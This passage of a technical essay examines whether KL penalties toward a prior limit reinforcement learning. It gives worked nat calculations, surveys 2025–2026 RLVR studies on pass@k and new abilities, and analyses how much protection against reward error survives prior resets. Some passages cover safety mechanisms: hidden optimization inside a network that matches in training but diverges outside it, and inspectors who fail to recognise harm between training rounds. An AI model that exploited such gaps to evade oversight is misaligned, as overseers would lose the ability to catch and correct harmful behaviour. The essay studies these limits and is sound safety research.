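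Optimization pressure is harder to measure when the agent sets up the search through its own actions. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that tests 100 designs and keeps the best. That selection amounts to about 3.6 nats. The agent then changes 100 to 1,000,000, an edit with a one-in-50 chance under the prior. The penalty on the agent's text for this edit is 3.9 nats, but the selection among designs now amounts to 12.8 nats. If the trusted engineers in the training data routinely ran searches of that size, the penalty might be almost zero.

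Designers could limit the agent's computing power or penalize unusual results from its programs. Penalizing unusual results would require a prior over designs as well as the one over text.

A search inside the neural network would be even harder to measure, because a KL penalty compares the probabilities of outputs, not the calculations that produce them. If one agent acts from habit and another searches for whatever earns the most reward, but both behave identically during training, their KL divergence from the prior is the same during training. They may still act very differently in a situation that training didn't include.

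## Does staying typical rule out results better than any seen before?

A system can stay near its prior and still produce exceptional results, but the penalty grows as those results become rarer under the prior. The penalty is modest for something the prior would occasionally produce, and prohibitive for something that depends on parts the prior hardly contains. A system can go further if its prior is updated as it changes, but then the original prior provides much less protection.

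Gao worried in 2022 that most good futures would look strange to us now. A penalty strong enough to prevent bizarre disasters might also prevent a cure that no doctor has imagined. Cohen and colleagues want such limits for safety, and accept that this means giving up the best policies.

### What rarity costs in nats

Always producing a one-in-a-billion output takes 20.7 nats, slightly more than the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment. Making the output a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats.

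A KL penalty also allows large improvements. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The table shows how often the tilted optimum gives a correct answer.

| Chance of a correct answer under the prior | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | 98.6% |
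| One in a trillion | under 0.001% | 0.05% | 6.7% |

At β = 0.04, a typical setting for GRPO, the KL penalty would hardly discourage a one-in-a-billion solution. But a training run that samples 16 answers per problem will almost certainly never produce that solution, so it can't reward it.

Divergence from the prior also adds up over separate choices. A plan that needs 100 independent decisions, each with a one-in-ten chance under the prior, requires a divergence of about 230 nats. Gao's objection is strongest for results that need many unusual steps.

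Nobody knows how many nats separate today's behavior from a good future, and the answer depends on whether the prior covers outcomes or actions. A modern city would be extremely improbable under a prior over outcomes learned in 1800. Much less of it would be improbable under a prior over actions, because its builders mostly dug, carried, measured and traded, as people already did in 1800.

### A generator that has never seen a face

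Gao predicted that an image model trained without faces would struggle to make good ones even with guidance, and the tilted formula suggests why. Suppose one picture in 10,000 from the prior shows the front of a car, and the classifier gives it a 50% chance of being a face. The classifier is certain about real faces, but the prior gives them a total probability of one in 10^30. Cars then remain more common than faces until *w* reaches about 86, far above any normal setting. If the prior gave faces a one-in-a-million chance instead, *w* = 7 would be enough to make faces more common than cars.

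The *Plug & Play* experiments described earlier gave mixed results for unfamiliar categories. They are only a loose test of Gao's prediction, because photographs in one category often show other things in the background, and the generator is from 2016.

Language models allow a cleaner test. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In the first stage of training, one setting was common and appeared in problems of 2 to 20 operations. The other was either absent or appeared rarely, and only in problems of two operations.

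Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models failed to carry their skills over to the rare setting when it had made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier data, but at 1% they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in it. This supports Gao's prediction about missing material, but it also shows that as little as 1% may be enough.

Results are more favorable when the parts are familiar and only the combination is new. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations then helped with problems of 15 to 20, which the original model almost never solved. Practice on the easier problems made answers more reliable but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 128 attempts.

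Researchers disagree about how much a model must already know about combining skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested models on questions that required both recalling learned facts and reading new ones, and found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine the two skills once it had mastered each separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained to combine given numbers to reach a target could also handle problems with more numbers and calculations arranged in unfamiliar ways.

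But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had mastered the separate skills learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had first seen examples of chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual math skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A broader dispute began in 2025 over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers usually measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

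Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Given 128 attempts at each problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of math problems than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest questions it had solved in another set, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

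Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their own controlled runs, so it wasn't what was limiting these models there. In one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. When they added a small penalty, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

The tilted formula makes every correct answer to a training problem more likely, so no training problem should become harder to solve. These losses must therefore come from how the algorithm learns from a limited number of samples.

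Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it can almost certainly solve it within 256. More practice on that problem therefore doesn't make it newly solvable, but it does make the model's answers less varied.

Their own run, also without a KL penalty, fits this account. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 ended above the base model's on both benchmarks. Those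 attempts included no correct answers to copy, so the model learned only to avoid the wrong ones.

Several other results from 2026 suggest that both sides were partly right:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. If the model had first studied worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable.
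- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that models tend to stay close to their starting point during this training. Hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long practice on them made it forget easier ones.
- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training, each starting with a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

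The last result depends on the teacher's solutions, which changed the prior before the reward did. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and take the high starting figure as proof that the knowledge was already there. Others would count the rise as new ability. Raising a solution's chance from one in a billion to one in ten reduces its rarity by about 18 nats and makes it usable in practice. Whether training can find such a solution matters more than whether we call it a new skill or a more reliable old one.

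The models in these studies are small by current standards. Larger AI systems trained largely on human text have recently proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, so they can go beyond what people have written. That answers Gao's objection only if a KL penalty kept those systems near a prior, and many developers now train without one. Mathematics also allows exact checking, so a system can search far from ordinary proofs and still reject mistakes.

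### Moving the prior

Cannell's reply to Gao was to retrain the planner on its own results. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, show that this can work. They taught a small model to find a route through a single room. They then joined rooms with corridors, connected the model's own routes into a solution for the larger maze, and trained the model on that solution. After 12 rounds, it could often find its way through 13 rooms without breaking the problem into parts.

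Success on multi-room mazes depended heavily on how accurately the model solved single rooms at the start. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 81% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19%. If errors are independent, joining 13 single-room routes gives a correct solution 92% of the time with the first model and 5% with the second.

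The model also failed to reach some results. In another task, it had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The researchers joined two strings and used the longer of their two runs as the answer, so no training answer was longer than the longest run in either part. Accuracy fell close to zero when the join created a run three symbols longer than any in either part. The model could build on its own results only in ways that the researchers' combining rule allowed.

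Developers of language models can also move the prior with the reference resets described earlier. NVIDIA researchers did this in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They had found that the KL penalty could dominate training as the model moved away from a fixed reference, leaving little room for improvement. They used a very small KL coefficient, β = 0.0001, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight stages over about 16,000 GPU hours.

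First-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in math, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. When the researchers extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a coding test dropped sharply. But each reset also cleared the training algorithm's internal state, so the new reference may not be the only reason the resets helped. In theory, the penalty at β = 0.0001 is so weak that even a fixed reference would barely restrain the optimum.

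In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on that run, tested whether models from the same series could solve problems that the base model could not. They allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved another 2,388.

On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% to the original's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the original's 40% with 1,024. On a few tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

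Chance accounts for some of these gains and losses. If both models have a one-in-8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, each has a 63% chance of solving it within 8,192 attempts. There is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it, and the same chance that only the base model does. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 175 and 48. Moving the reference let training continue, but in this case it mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

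*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends preserving the base model's behavior on problems it rarely solves and optimizing harder on the rest. Staying close to the old prior on the rarely solved problems protects the model's ability to solve them rather than limiting it.

### What protection is left?

Suppose the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. Each round multiplies the last distribution by exp(λ*r*), so after *k* rounds

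p_k(x) ∝ p_(k−1)(x) · exp(λ*r*(x)) ∝ p0(x) · exp(*k*λ*r*(x)).

This is one tilt of *k*λ from the first prior, as in the earlier example of ten rounds, so the first prior protects against errors in the reward exactly as much as it would after a single round at pressure *k*λ.

The divergence grows even faster than the pressure. In the bell curve example, each round has a KL divergence of λ²/2 from the round before, but after *k* rounds the total from the first prior is *k*²λ²/2. Ten rounds at λ = 1, each 0.5 nats from the one before, end 50 nats from the first prior. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence can exceed the sum of the steps, as in the red-button example.

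Correcting the reward between rounds doesn't undo earlier mistakes. Suppose the first reward is the true value *V* plus an error *X*, and the designers correct it to *V* before the second round. The result is the first prior tilted by λ(2*V* + *X*). The second round doubles the weight on the true value but leaves the weight on the error unchanged. To remove the error, the designers would have to return to the first prior or train against the error.

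Moving in steps has one advantage over a single large tilt, because people can examine examples of where training is heading before each step. At λ = 1, about one output in six already scores as well as the next round's average, but only about one draw in 10^23 from the first prior would score as well as the average after ten rounds.

In the earlier two-feature example with a correlation of −0.5, suppose inspectors check 1,000 outputs after each round at λ = 1. The number of ruinous ones would rise from about 1 to 6 and then 23, which would give the inspectors good reason to stop if they recognized the ruin. The method fails if they don't recognize it, if they learn of it only after irreversible harm, or if it appears suddenly at a later step.

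Designers can also keep two references. In a method for training image generators, Cao and colleagues use a moving copy of the model to steady each update and a separate penalty to keep the model near the frozen original. They point out that the moving copy does not limit drift over a long run. The penalty does, but Gao's objection then applies again, because a limit tight enough to prevent drift may also prevent improvement. Designers could loosen the limit a few nats at a time and check the results before continuing, provided they can still judge them.
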